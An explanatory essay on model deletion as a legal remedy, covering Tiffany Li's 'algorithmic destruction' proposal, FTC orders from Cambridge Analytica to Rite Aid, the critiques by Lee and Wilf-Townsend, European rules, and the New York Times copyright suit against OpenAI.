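# Responses to Tiffany C. Li's proposal to destroy AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data

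## What Li proposed, the drawbacks she conceded and how others cite her

Algorithmic destruction is Tiffany C. Li's name for a legal remedy that makes a company delete unlawfully obtained data and the machine learning models it trained on that data. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, issued the first such order in 2019, against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Li set out a theory of the remedy in her 2022 SMU Law Review article, *Algorithmic Destruction*, and argued that lawmakers should consider making it an individual right.

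Li studies privacy and technology law and now teaches at Southwestern Law School in Los Angeles. In 2018, before making the proposal, she co-wrote an article on artificial intelligence and the right to be forgotten, the European rule that lets people have some of their personal data erased.

Much has been written about the remedy since 2022, and many writers call it by a more neutral name, model deletion. Few writers argue with Li. Most critics object to the wording of the FTC's orders, or to what private litigants now ask of courts, and cite her as one of the remedy's proponents.

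### Why deleting the data leaves something behind

Everalbum, a California company, ran a photo storage app called Ever that grouped users' pictures by the people in them. The Georgetown law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend (2025) writes in *The Deletion Remedy* that the company trained a face recognition algorithm on its users' photos to build this feature.

A neural network, the type of model behind many current systems, consists largely of numbers called weights, which determine the output for any input. A typical face recognition network turns a photograph of a face into a string of numbers. The FTC's order, which Fox Rothschild's *FTC Consent Order Provides Insight on Conspicuous Disclosure* summarizes, uses the term "face embedding" for such a string. The strings for two photographs should be similar if both show the same woman and different otherwise. An untrained network does not achieve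 this, so the developer feeds in photographs, measures the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. If *w* stands for the weights and *L*(*x*, *w*) for the error on photograph *x*, one step of training replaces *w* with *w* − η∇*L*(*x*, *w*), where η is a small step size and ∇*L* is the direction in which the error grows fastest.

After a million such steps, the finished weights equal the starting weights plus a million small corrections, at least one of which came from a particular user's picture. If that user closes her account and the company erases the picture, the weights don't change, and the model goes on sorting faces. The company can't just subtract her correction, because the training procedure computed every later correction from weights that hers had already changed. This is why a trained model "cannot simply be wound back", in the words of IAPP's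 *Explaining model disgorgement*, a guide for privacy professionals. Retraining from the beginning without her picture would work, but it can cost millions of dollars for a large model.

Li uses the term "algorithmic shadow" for the imprint that training data leaves in a model and that remains after the data is deleted. In her curriculum vitae, Li (2023) describes the article as classifying a new category of privacy harms that arise from this shadow. The right to have one's data deleted, which most privacy laws offer, does not address these harms.

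Wilf-Townsend, who adopts the term from her, describes two ways such harm can occur. A model may reproduce pieces of its training data. In November 2023, Google researchers reported that they had extracted more than 10,000 verbatim training examples from ChatGPT. Or a model may reproduce none of it and still support inferences about people, including people who were never in the training data. The second fits Everalbum better, since a face recognition model remains useful on the faces of people who never installed the app.

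Lydia Belkadi and Jasserand (2023), researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium, responded to this part of Li's article in *From Algorithmic Destruction to Algorithmic Imprint*. They read Li as exploring the possibility that the FTC orders deletion because models retain traces of personal data. They replied that the FTC has never given this reason, and that a deletion order follows from the company's deception whether or not the model holds any traces. They added that the legal scholars who write of shadows had not relied on experiments showing what a model contains, and that regulators should establish this before imposing duties to delete or retrain.

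They are right about the FTC, whose officials justified the orders by saying that companies should not profit from illegal data practices. But that point concerns the agency's motives and does not refute Li's argument that deleting data does not undo its effects. Their complaint about evidence was stronger in mid-2023 than a few months later, when the ChatGPT extraction appeared, though extracting data from a language model doesn't show what a face recognition model contains. Part of the trouble is that "shadow" covers both a photograph's influence on the weights, which follows from the arithmetic of training, and recoverable personal information, which someone has to demonstrate for each model.

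### The three orders Li built on

Before these orders, the FTC let companies keep algorithms they had trained on unlawfully obtained data. When it fined Google in 2019 for collecting children's data on YouTube, Commissioner Rohit Chopra dissented, partly because the fine would not take away the value an algorithm had gained from training on that data.

The Cambridge Analytica case began with an app that told Facebook users it would not collect identifiable information. According to Byte Back's *FTC Issues Opinion and Order Against Cambridge Analytica for Deceiving Facebook Users* (2019), the app took data from some 250,000 to 270,000 users and 50 to 65 million of their Facebook friends, which Cambridge Analytica then used for voter profiling and targeted advertising. The company filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and never answered the FTC's complaint, as Benton Institute's *FTC Issues Opinion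 and Order Against Cambridge Analytica* notes. The FTC decided the case on the undisputed facts and found the company liable on all three counts. Its final order gave the company ten days to delete the data and any "algorithms or equations, that originated, in whole or in part," from it. Belkadi and Jasserand list the case among the FTC's settlements, but the people who settled were the company's former chief executive, Alexander Nix, and the app's developer, Aleksandr Kogan.

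Everalbum settled with the FTC in 2021. The FTC had accused it of misleading users about their control over face recognition, and of keeping the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts believing that this would delete their photos. In a letter to a commenter, the FTC listed what Everalbum had to delete: the photos and videos of users who had asked for deactivation, the face recognition data it had created without express consent, and the models. The FTC's order calls the models "Affected Work Product", a term that covers every model or algorithm the company built, "in whole or in part", with biometric information from the app's users. The FTC later reused this definition. Everalbum had 90 days to destroy the work product and confirm in a sworn statement that it had done so.

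In March 2022 the FTC used nearly the same language against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, whose weight-loss app had collected data from children under 13 in violation of the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). The companies had to pay $1.5 million, delete the children's data unless a parent had since consented, and destroy every model developed with it, according to DataEthics' *Deceptive Data Practices Can Lead to AI Model Destruction* and the text of the order.

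The words "in whole or in part" set no minimum share of unlawfully obtained data. They cover a model trained on a million photographs even if only one was obtained unlawfully, and Wilf-Townsend later objected on this basis that the remedy can be grossly disproportionate. The three cases also gave Li limited support. One respondent was a bankrupt firm that offered no defence, and the others agreed to terms, so no judge had to decide whether the FTC had the power to order deletion, or when a model is too valuable or too loosely connected to the wrong to destroy.

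### A remedy for regulators and a right for individuals

Li made two claims about model deletion, the second much bolder than the first. The first is that it works as an enforcement tool where deleting data and imposing fines fall short. Many others agreed, including some within the FTC. Li called the agency's decision to use model deletion "one of the most revolutionary calls the FTC has ever made regarding AI".

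Her second claim was that lawmakers should consider making algorithmic disgorgement "a privacy right to be included in privacy laws". (Disgorgement is the FTC commissioners' term, which Li used alongside her own.) A remedy becomes available only after someone has brought a case and won or settled it, and in the three cases above the FTC alone chose whether to ask for it. A right in a privacy statute would belong to the person whose data went into the model. Because a model's weights can't be separated by person, if a company unlawfully trains one model on a million people's photographs, each of those people might have a right to have the entire model destroyed. Wilf-Townsend found that no law had gone that far as of 2025.

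In a passage that Wilf-Townsend quotes, Li conceded that such a right "would increase the potential compliance burdens on companies" but wrote that it might also strengthen deterrence, by raising the risks enough that companies would take more care with data and machine learning. Both effects arise because losing a model would harm a company. Whether the extra care is worth the burden depends on how often the right would destroy a useful model over a trivial share of its data, which Li could not have learned from the three orders.

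Wilf-Townsend complains that the costs of model deletion have gone mostly unexplored, but he names Li's discussion of them as one of the three most detailed. Li's 2023 curriculum vitae describes a project, then in progress, on "fair algorithmic use" of personal data. It started from the premise that privacy law prevents many beneficial uses of such data in AI, and it proposed a four-factor test modelled on fair use, the copyright doctrine that permits some copying without permission. Such a test would make some uses of personal data lawful and so leave fewer models open to destruction. The project does not appear in her 2026 curriculum vitae.

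### Early supporters

Jevan Hutson, a Seattle privacy lawyer, and Ben Winters of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, took up Li's proposal most directly. In their conference draft, *America's Next "Stop Model!"*, Hutson and Winters (2022) thanked her for her "initial work" and described their treatment of legislation, which could make deletion either a right or a remedy, as a direct extension of hers.

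Hutson and Winters extended the idea from privacy law to anti-discrimination and intellectual property law, and from the FTC to state attorneys general and other federal agencies. They also examined the FTC's legal authority to seek model deletion, which Li's three cases had left untested. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that Section 13(b) of the FTC Act does not let the agency obtain monetary relief such as the return of profits. Hutson and Winters concluded that the FTC could not rely on that section for model deletion either, but could still obtain it in settlements and, arguably, against companies that violate its final orders. They wanted legislatures to write the remedy into statute to protect it from challenge.

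Hutson and Winters openly acknowledged the practical problems in their draft. A company may have adapted a model it bought ready-made, or may have no record of which data went into which model, so an agency can barely trace the deletion it has to verify. They answered that the threat of deletion would push companies to keep better records. That is plausible for firms that expect to be caught, but it doesn't help a regulator when a firm has kept no records.

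Emma Elder's *Wrongful Improvers as a Guiding Principle for Application of the FTC's IP Deletion Requirement* (2022) drew an analogy from property law. If someone knowingly improves another person's property, the wrongful improver rule gives the owner title to the improved property, however much its value has risen. Elder treated consumer data as the property and the algorithm as the improvement. She therefore argued that the FTC should order deletion for any type of misappropriated data, biometric or not, and that the company should lose both its copy of the algorithm and all intellectual property rights in it. The analogy explains why a company can't keep a model just because it spent money on it. It fits less well in other respects, since the rule gives the improved property to the owner, while deletion gives consumers nothing. The rule also applies to someone who acted knowingly, while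 the FTC's wording requires no finding about what the company knew.

Like Elder, Joshua Goland (2024) wrote about the FTC's practice. His article *Algorithmic Disgorgement*, already in circulation in 2023, traced the agency's shift from letting violators keep their algorithms to requiring their deletion. Belkadi and Jasserand report his reservation that the FTC used generic wording in cases with quite different facts, which resulted in the destruction of every model affected by the tainted data.

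By this time the remedy had several names. FTC officials called it algorithmic disgorgement, by analogy with the traditional remedy that makes a wrongdoer give up the profit from the wrong. Hutson and Winters admitted in their draft that the term was imperfect, since disgorged money usually goes to someone but nobody receives a destroyed model. They noted Li's preference for "destruction", and in the subtitle of their final article, published in 2024, they replaced "Algorithmic Disgorgement" with "Model Deletion". Wilf-Townsend chose the same term for a further reason: the orders are aimed mainly at models, and an algorithm, strictly speaking, is the procedure a developer runs to produce a model. Li also used "machine unlearning" as a synonym, although computer scientists generally use it to mean removing data's influence while keeping the model.

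### What later writers cite Li for

Wilf-Townsend makes the fullest use of Li's article, citing it for the algorithmic shadow, the limits of data deletion, the individual right and the drawbacks. He relies on her mostly to explain the remedy's benefits, and directs his criticism at the FTC's formula. Christina Lee's *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2025) cites Li in a footnote as the source of the term "algorithmic destruction", but keeps the FTC's term for its own critique of how regulators and litigants use the remedy. Computer scientists have also cited the article for the name. Margot Kaminski's 2025 Jotwell review of Wilf-Townsend and Lee credits Chopra and his fellow commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter with promoting the remedy inside the FTC, and does not mention Li.

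Li reports in her July 2026 curriculum vitae that Daniel Solove and Paul Schwartz include an excerpt from the article in their law school casebook, *Information Privacy Law*, and that technology companies and government agencies have circulated the article internally.

Li was presenting the paper by January 2021, before the FTC had made the Everalbum order final. In April 2022 she discussed it on the Techdirt podcast, in an episode titled *Algorithmic Destruction* (2022). According to the episode's description, policymakers were ignoring the effect of data deletion on trained models. She gave talks on the paper at Yale and George Washington University in March 2023. In January 2025 she presented it again at the annual conference of the Association of American Law Schools, where she also sat on a panel about remedies in public and private law. Her 2026 list of publications includes no later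 article on the remedy or reply to its critics.

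## The Rite Aid order and the effect on companies that did nothing wrong

Commissioners Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, the main promoters of model deletion inside the FTC, wanted to stop companies profiting from illegal conduct. In July 2019, as Wilf-Townsend recounts, Chopra objected that an FTC settlement let Facebook keep the benefits of face recognition technology it had built by misusing data. When Everalbum settled in January 2021, he wrote that the company had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception" and called the new policy "an important course correction". He has also argued that large companies treat repeated violations as a cost of doing business. Meredith Whittaker, a former FTC adviser on AI, made a similar point in CyberScoop's *The FTC’s biggest AI enforcement tool?* (2023), saying that a fine of a few million dollars means nothing to such companies because their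 money is in their data and models.

Slaughter's fullest statement is *Algorithms and Economic Justice* (Slaughter, Kopec and Batal, August 2021), which called the remedy "innovative and promising" for the same reason. The article also lists ways algorithms cause harm, several of them unrelated to how a company got its data. Amazon, for example, abandoned a hiring algorithm that had learned to discriminate against women from résumés that came mostly from men. Slaughter's reason for deleting models does not cover a case like that, where the fault lies in how the model works. Two years later, the FTC brought such a case against Rite Aid and still ordered deletion.

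### Legal authority after *AMG Capital*

No statute mentions model deletion, and according to Wilf-Townsend no court had ruled on it by 2025. Slaughter and her co-authors based the remedy on the FTC's power to order relief "reasonably tailored to the violation of the law". But Hutson and Winters read *AMG Capital*, the Supreme Court's April 2021 decision against monetary relief under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, as barring model deletion under that section too.

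Wilf-Townsend disagrees. He argues that *AMG* concerned money a company must hand over for past conduct, whereas a deletion order controls the company's future conduct and transfers no money, so a court could still grant one as an injunction. Margot Kaminski, who describes this argument in her Jotwell review, finds it fascinating that the remedy may survive because "disgorgement" is the wrong name for it.

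The argument is sound but limited, and it fits badly with the reasons the commissioners gave. Chopra's phrase "fruits of its deception" describes a remedy that takes away the gain from a past wrong, and a company fighting deletion in court would surely quote him. The company could add that losing a model worth $50 million costs it as much as a $50 million payment. The FTC would do better to argue that the model will cause further harm if the company keeps it, which the FTC would then have to prove.

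The FTC has so far rarely needed to argue the point in court. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, wrote in a client note on the Weight Watchers settlement that most FTC cases settle, and that a settlement can contain terms a court might never have ordered. They also noted that the FTC can still obtain "fencing-in" relief, meaning restrictions that aim to prevent new violations and are broader than the original one. They expected the agency to keep seeking deletion until a court stopped it.

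Kaminski thinks that both Wilf-Townsend and Christina Lee, the other author she reviews, miss part of the explanation. The FTC used deletion more after it lost monetary remedies in *AMG* in 2021, and she suggests that Chopra and Slaughter may have been building a replacement. The dates only partly support this. The Cambridge Analytica order and the Everalbum settlement came before *AMG*, so the loss of monetary relief can't explain why the FTC invented the remedy. Nor does it explain every later order, since the FTC can still collect civil penalties under the children's privacy law COPPA and did so in the Weight Watchers case while also requiring deletion. Kaminski's account works better for cases where the FTC had only its general power over unfair and deceptive practices, under which a first violation carries no civil penalty.

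### How the later orders varied

In May 2023 the FTC proposed a settlement requiring Edmodo, an education technology company, to delete any models it had developed with schoolchildren's data. At about the same time it proposed two settlements with Amazon companies. Ring, which makes home security cameras, had to delete algorithms and other products derived from customers' videos that it had unlawfully reviewed. The settlement over Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, required the deletion of children's data, location data and other voice recordings, but CyberScoop does not count it among the FTC's model deletion cases. Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya still used the Alexa settlement to warn AI companies that "machine learning is no excuse to break the law".

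Ben Wiseman, then an acting associate director in the FTC's privacy division, told CyberScoop that model deletion was a significant part of the agency's strategy and that its use depended on the facts of each case. The FTC had published no guidelines on which facts mattered, so a company with a large model trained partly on children's recordings could not tell whether the agency would treat it like Edmodo or like Alexa.

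Lawyers for technology companies took the remedy as given and told clients how to avoid it. They were responding more to the FTC's settlements and Slaughter's speeches than to Li. According to Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms*, Kate Berry of Davis Wright Tremaine expected the FTC to start formally demanding information about AI, and lawyers at Orrick advised AI developers to consider properly notifying people how their data is processed. Gesser and colleagues told companies to record which data went into each significant model, so that they could prove other models were untouched, and to prepare to replace a model within 90 days. They also suggested warning the board and investors, and looking into insurance. Mintz (2024), another law firm, pointed out that the threat was real, since Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, had confirmed to the FTC in January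 2022 that it had deleted its models. Locke Lord (2024) called the FTC's approach a significant shift in enforcement. Hodge (2025), in *Understanding Algorithmic Disgorgement Risks of AI-Based Tools*, warned risk managers that deletion could disrupt a wide range of businesses, including some not directly involved.

### What Rite Aid did and what it had to delete

Rite Aid, a US drugstore chain, used face recognition in hundreds of its stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC's complaint, the company and its contractors built a database of people it suspected of wrongdoing, using many poor-quality images from security cameras and employees' phones. When the software matched a customer's face to one of these images, it alerted staff. Some employees then followed customers, searched them, told them to leave or called the police. The software produced thousands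 of false matches, and the FTC alleged that these were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian communities.

The FTC announced the case on December 19, 2023. Mintz quotes its accusation that Rite Aid failed to "implement reasonable procedures and prevent harm to consumers". The alleged failures included not testing the system's accuracy and not training employees to expect errors.

The settlement banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. It also required the company to delete the images it had collected for the system and any models or algorithms developed with them. Rite Aid had to instruct third parties that had received the images from it to delete the images and any models they had trained on them.

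Lee regards this clause as a marked change. The orders against Cambridge Analytica, Everalbum and Weight Watchers dealt with what those companies had built themselves. Under the Rite Aid order, a software supplier that had improved its product with the drugstore's images would be told to destroy that product, even though the FTC had not accused the supplier of anything and the supplier had not agreed to the order. An FTC settlement binds the company that signs it, so the supplier might have been free to refuse. But few companies with customers to reassure would want to keep a model that the FTC had publicly said should be destroyed.

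### Deletion as disgorgement and deletion as recall

Christina Lee, a visiting professor at George Washington University Law School, argues in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* that the FTC has been using two different remedies under one name. The paper was forthcoming in the UC Irvine Law Review when she discussed it on the *Scaling Laws* podcast in August 2026 (Frazier and Lee, 2026). The podcast's summary describes Rite Aid as the turning point because the alleged wrong in that case was the unfair use of face recognition rather than unlawful data collection.

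Under what she calls data-based disgorgement, a developer must give up a model it trained on data it should not have had, even if the model is harmless. Everalbum is the clearest case, because its face recognition worked well enough but the company had deceived the people whose photos it used. Use-based disgorgement depends instead on what happens when someone uses the model. A face recognition system that repeatedly gets innocent shoppers searched is dangerous even if its developer obtained every photograph lawfully.

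Lee compares the use-based remedy to a product recall. According to Kaminski's Jotwell review, a regulator who wants a recall has to show a pattern of hazardous defects in normal or foreseeable use, but not that the manufacturer did anything wrong. Recalls also vary with the seriousness of the defect, from adding a warning label or making a small repair to ending production and refunding buyers. Regulators order some recalls, and companies carry out many others voluntarily or after pressure from a regulator. Lee argues that this range of options lets regulators protect the public while keeping a useful product available despite some risk. Model deletion offers no such range, since a company either keeps the model or destroys it. Lee also notes that the European Union's AI Act already lets authorities order the recall or withdrawal of AI systems.

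Kaminski finds the distinction convincing, and it does reveal a gap in the commissioners' reasoning. If a company obtained its data lawfully, the FTC has no profit from illegal data to take away, so it needs another justification for deletion, which recalling a dangerous product would provide. That justification would also make the legal argument about *AMG* easier, because a recall is plainly meant to prevent future harm.

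The Rite Aid order does not fit the comparison with a recall very well. The alleged wrong concerned how Rite Aid used face recognition, but the deletion clause kept the wording of the older orders and covered models developed with Rite Aid's images. If a supplier had trained its matching software entirely on other photographs, the clause would not have covered that software, even if it produced the false alerts. If the same supplier had used a few Rite Aid images to train a harmless program for estimating the lighting in a shop, it would have had to delete that program. A recall would have removed the matching software but not the lighting program. Rite Aid had also stopped using face recognition more than three years before the settlement, so it had no system in operation to recall. The five-year ban did most of what a recall would do, and the deletion clause added a remedy based on data.

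### The rest of the supply chain

The second half of Lee's article is about the algorithmic supply chain, the different parties that supply data, build a model, adapt it and use it in products. She argues, against the FTC and private litigants who ask for deletion, that it may have little effect on the company that broke the law and may do the most harm to companies that did not.

Suppose a data broker steals millions of private messages from a dating site and sells them, with forged consent records, to a developer. The developer trains a language model on these messages and a far larger amount of lawful text, then licenses the model to a hospital, a translation agency and a tutoring company. Each customer trains its copy a little further on its own documents. The tutoring company ends up with weights *w* + *d*, where *w* is the developer's weights and *d* is the change made by the company's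 own training. Because *d* only works as a correction to *w*, the company can't give up *w* and keep using *d*.

The stolen messages helped produce all four models. An order with the FTC's usual wording would require the developer to destroy the original, and a clause like the one in Rite Aid would require it to tell its three customers to delete theirs. The broker has no model to delete. Gesser and colleagues had noticed a similar problem inside single companies, where one model's output is often another's input, so one order may stop a whole chain of models from working.

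Lee's objections are persuasive here, but less so if the developer stole the messages itself, because deletion then first affects the company at fault. If the law spared every customer's copy, a developer could protect an unlawful model by licensing it widely before the FTC acted. Customers can ask for compensation in their contracts, though that is worth little if the developer goes bankrupt. They can also check a supplier's data before they buy, as Gesser and colleagues recommend, but an ordinary check wouldn't uncover good forgeries.

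The objection about innocent users is strongest when the complaint concerns how one company uses a shared model. Suppose all the training data was lawful, but the tutoring company uses its copy to accuse students of cheating, often wrongly. Deleting the original model and every copy would end the false accusations, but it would also shut down harmless services at the hospital and the translation agency. Withdrawing the tutoring company's product would be enough. Lee's comparison with recalls is useful here because a recall targets the product that causes the harm.

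According to Kaminski, Lee accepts that deletion may be justified on consumer protection grounds if the offence is egregious or the potential harm is great, but thinks many cases will not meet this standard. On the podcast, Lee and Frazier also discussed milder alternatives, including injunctions, further training to correct a fault, filters on a model's output, and training-data attribution, which estimates how much particular data contributed to what a model does.

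An essay in Lawfare argues that deletion also punishes the public, because it throws away valuable data and perhaps scientific advances. It proposes publishing the wrongfully obtained data instead, so that the offender loses its exclusive advantage and everyone else can use the data. This might be tolerable for some commercial data, but in the Everalbum case it would have meant publishing the private photos of people who had asked the company to stop storing them, which would have harmed them far more than the original wrong did.

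Wilf-Townsend considers the FTC's use of the remedy so far plausibly proportionate. Lee and the Lawfare essay raise a concern about what the wording of the orders would allow, so they don't need to show that the agency has already ruined an innocent company. Li's article gives more cause for this concern than the FTC's practice does. She wrote before Rite Aid, about orders against companies that had broken the law themselves, but the individual right she suggested could reach further. An agency can choose to leave the hospital alone, but if the dating site's users held such a right, the hospital would be safe only if millions of people all made that choice or the statute exempted it.

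### The FTC and European regulators since 2025

The FTC now appears less inclined to use the remedy. On March 30, 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador said at a privacy conference in Washington that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures". He said all options remained available but that a remedy "needs to actually solve the problem". Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, took his remarks as a sign that the agency could abandon deletion. Deletion had been a common term in privacy settlements under Lina Khan, who chaired the agency until January 2025.

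Two recent settlements support their reading. On the day Meador spoke, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating companies OkCupid and Match Group Americas over allegedly deceptive data practices. It forbids them to misrepresent what they do with data, but doesn't require them to pay anything or delete any data. Disney settled with the FTC for $10 million over alleged COPPA violations and didn't have to delete any data either, whereas Weight Watchers, accused under the same law in 2022, had to destroy its models.

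Meador was describing a preference, so a later commission could return to the older practice without any change in the law. Kaminski predicted in September 2025 that the possibility of deletion would matter in settlement negotiations, because she expected the United States to regulate AI mainly after products reach the market. For now, the FTC has less leverage in those negotiations, because a company has less reason to fear deletion when a commissioner has publicly called it extreme.

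European data protection authorities can order a company to erase a model, but under conditions that the FTC's formula lacks. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, described these conditions in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024. If a company has developed a model with unlawfully processed personal data, an authority may fine the company, temporarily restrict its processing or order it to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If erasing that part is impossible, the authority may order the company to erase the whole dataset or the model. It must consider whether this is proportionate, and it may take into account whether the company could fix the problem by retraining the model.

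The Board also expects companies that use a model someone else built to assess appropriately whether the developer processed personal data unlawfully, so a hospital that asked no questions would be in a weaker position than one that investigated. If the model is anonymous, meaning that nobody is reasonably likely to be able to extract personal data from it, the developer's earlier violation does not make later use of the model unlawful under European data protection law. The FTC's orders contain no such exception. What happens to a model in Europe can therefore depend on how much personal data remains in it, which is the question Li raised with her algorithmic shadow.

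## The New York Times suit against OpenAI and the objection that deletion is disproportionate

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on December 27, 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles to build the language models behind ChatGPT. Besides money and an injunction, the newspaper asked the court to order the destruction of all GPT models, other large language models and training sets that contain its articles. It repeated the request in the same words in its *Redlined Third Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in June.

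The Times was not the only plaintiff to seek the destruction of AI models. By February 2024, four of the 16 copyright complaints against makers of generative AI explicitly asked for it, according to a count by the copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson that Wilf-Townsend quotes. These suits rest on copyright and do not draw on Li's work, which was about personal data. But they let her critics point to much larger models than the specialised ones in the early FTC cases.

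The Times's request covers training sets as well as models. Local News Matters points out that losing the training data would keep OpenAI from rebuilding its technology. A training set that contains Times articles also contains text from many other sources, and the request, as worded, calls for destroying all of it.

### What the Copyright Act permits

The Times relies on the Copyright Act, 17 U.S.C. § 503(b). It says that a court, as part of its final judgment, "may order the destruction or other reasonable disposition" of infringing copies and of "articles by means of which" someone could reproduce them. Printing plates and film negatives are typical examples.

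A language model might fall under this provision in two ways. It might be a copy, if its weights encode whole passages of an article. The Times alleges that OpenAI's models have memorized its work. Or the model might resemble a printing plate, because a user can sometimes get it to produce such a passage. Wilf-Townsend thinks the second reading plausibly allows a court to order deletion.

The word "may" leaves the decision to the judge. Courts asked to order destruction apply the ordinary test for a permanent injunction, which the Supreme Court set out in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006). The plaintiff must show that it has suffered an irreparable injury, that money cannot compensate for it, that the balance of hardships favours an injunction, and that an injunction would not harm the public interest.

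The second of these may be hard for the Times. It says in its complaint that damages would not be an adequate remedy, but also that its articles have a well-established market and that licences bring it millions of dollars a year. A court could conclude that OpenAI should simply pay for a licence. The newspaper's best answer is that ChatGPT keeps drawing readers away, so one payment for past copying would not end the injury.

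### Where the case stands

The suit is now part of a consolidated case before Judge Sidney Stein in New York. On September 4, 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and a group of five news organizations that includes the Times each asked him to decide central questions without a trial. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, the publishers say 10.8 million articles were taken.

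The main dispute is about fair use. OpenAI argues that training a model transforms the articles into something new, while the Times argues that the companies used its journalism to build commercial substitutes for it. The US Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reported that Stein would probably rule within months on whether the case, or parts of it, should go to trial in 2027. He had not ruled by November 2, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

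If Stein finds that the training was fair use, the request for destruction loses most of its basis. He could also find infringement in something other than training. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked to file a brief supporting neither side. The foundation argues that the training was probably fair use but that ChatGPT probably infringes copyright when it fetches web pages and reproduces them in its answers. Destroying a model would be a poor remedy for that, since OpenAI could connect the same web-browsing feature to another model.

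Wilf-Townsend found no court ruling on model deletion as of 2025, and the leading American decisions on AI training have concerned fair use rather than remedies. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by book authors, Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on books was fair use but building a library of pirated copies was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reports. The authors still had a claim over the pirated files but little ground for challenging the models. When Anthropic settled later that year, it agreed to pay the authors and destroy the pirated files, but it kept its models.

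### Wilf-Townsend's case against the "no bad bytes" rule

Wilf-Townsend supports model deletion in some cases but objects to the FTC's "in whole or in part" formula, which he calls a "no bad bytes" rule. The rule applies regardless of how much the unlawful data contributed to the model, whether the company knew about the data, or what the model is worth. He writes that if OpenAI had unlawfully used one 500-word blog post, the rule would allow the destruction of its main assets.

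He accepts that the early FTC orders were plausibly proportionate, because the companies had built specialised tools largely from unlawfully obtained data. Cambridge Analytica had invested heavily in getting the Facebook data for its targeting models. Everalbum had mixed its users' photos with public datasets, but anyone could get those datasets, so the users' photos probably gave the model most of its commercial value. In cases like these, the value of the model is a reasonable estimate of what the company gained by breaking the law.

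That estimate matters because FTC officials justified the remedy by analogy with disgorgement, which reaches only the net profit attributable to the wrong. The claimant must offer evidence for at least a reasonable approximation of that profit, and the profit can't be too remote from the wrong. If a company earns $10 million from a product and $50,000 of it can be traced to a stolen design, the company gives up $50,000. Wilf-Townsend quotes Massachusetts's highest court, which said that the recovery should reflect the unjust enrichment "and no more". An order to delete a $10 million model over $50,000 worth of data would fail this standard.

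Finally, Wilf-Townsend considers how the threat of deletion would affect settlements. Suppose the blogger in his example lost $200 in licence fees and the model cost $78 million to train, the estimate he cites for OpenAI's GPT-4. If she can credibly threaten to have the model destroyed, it would make sense for OpenAI to pay her far more than $200 to settle. The next blogger could then make the same threat. He compares this to a tax on the developer's continued existence, set regardless of the harm to any claimant. An agency might hold back in such a case, but he doubts that a private litigant would.

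The same bargaining also makes actual destruction less likely. A plaintiff who wins a deletion order can give up the right to enforce it in exchange for money, and will if the company offers more than the plaintiff thinks destruction is worth. Wilf-Townsend finds this acceptable when most of the model's value comes from the plaintiff's data, because the plaintiff then collects roughly what the company wrongly gained. Public agencies can't easily make such a deal, so he advises them to take extra care before they destroy something valuable.

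### Shakespeare's share of GPT-4

To show the scale of the problem, Wilf-Townsend imagines that it had been unlawful to train GPT-4 on Shakespeare. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and 100 tokens correspond to about 75 English words. Shakespeare's complete works run to 884,647 words, and OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. So:

884,647 × 100/75 ≈ 1,180,000 tokens

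1,180,000 / 13,000,000,000,000 ≈ 0.000009%

Shakespeare's works would make up about one token in 11 million of GPT-4's training text. If OpenAI had obtained them unlawfully, the FTC's formula would require it to delete GPT-4. The company would lose what it had spent on computing and everything the model had learned from the rest of the text, including how to write software and translate. Wilf-Townsend expects that GPT-4 would do most of these things about as well without training on Shakespeare.

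The calculation measures Shakespeare's share of the data, which can differ greatly from his share of the value. His works would account for about $7 of the $78 million training cost if it were divided by token count. Their actual value could be much higher, since people like to ask about Shakespeare and a model that couldn't quote *Hamlet* would reflect badly on its developer. It could also be close to zero, because a model trained without the complete works would still learn much of their content from the many quotations and commentaries on the web. Wilf-Townsend notes that the value of data depends on its quality as well as its amount, and that quality varies with the task.

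If the publishers' 10.8 million articles average 1,000 words and OpenAI used each of them once, they come to about 14 billion tokens, or 0.1% of GPT-4's reported training data. That is roughly 12,000 times as much as Shakespeare. The Times would reply that token counts understate its contribution, since it alleges that the companies curated the data to feature its work disproportionately. Carefully edited news is probably worth more per word than the average web page, though nobody has shown how much more.

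### His test for judges

Wilf-Townsend would have a judge first estimate roughly how much the model is worth and what fraction of that value comes from the unlawful data. If most of it does, deletion will usually be appropriate. If not, the judge should consider how blameworthy the company was, compare the hardship of deletion with the hardship of leaving the model in place, and ask whether a milder order would work.

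The objection that deletion is disproportionate fails for Cambridge Analytica because its targeting models would have been worth little without the Facebook data. A judge could therefore order their deletion without calculating exact values. The company had also deceived the people whose data it took.

For a large language model with a small share of unlawful data, the outcome depends on the other three considerations. Culpability is in dispute in the Times case. *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense* (Davies and Guaglione, September 2026) reported on newly unsealed material that publishers hoped would strengthen their position. According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), OpenAI denies bypassing paywalls and says it used a blocklist to filter out the publishers' websites. Wilf-Townsend treats repeated, knowing violations as a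 reason for a harsher remedy and honest uncertainty about the law as a reason for a milder one. OpenAI can point to the Justice Department's support as evidence that its view of fair use was at least reasonable, but that would not excuse it for bypassing a paywall, if it did so.

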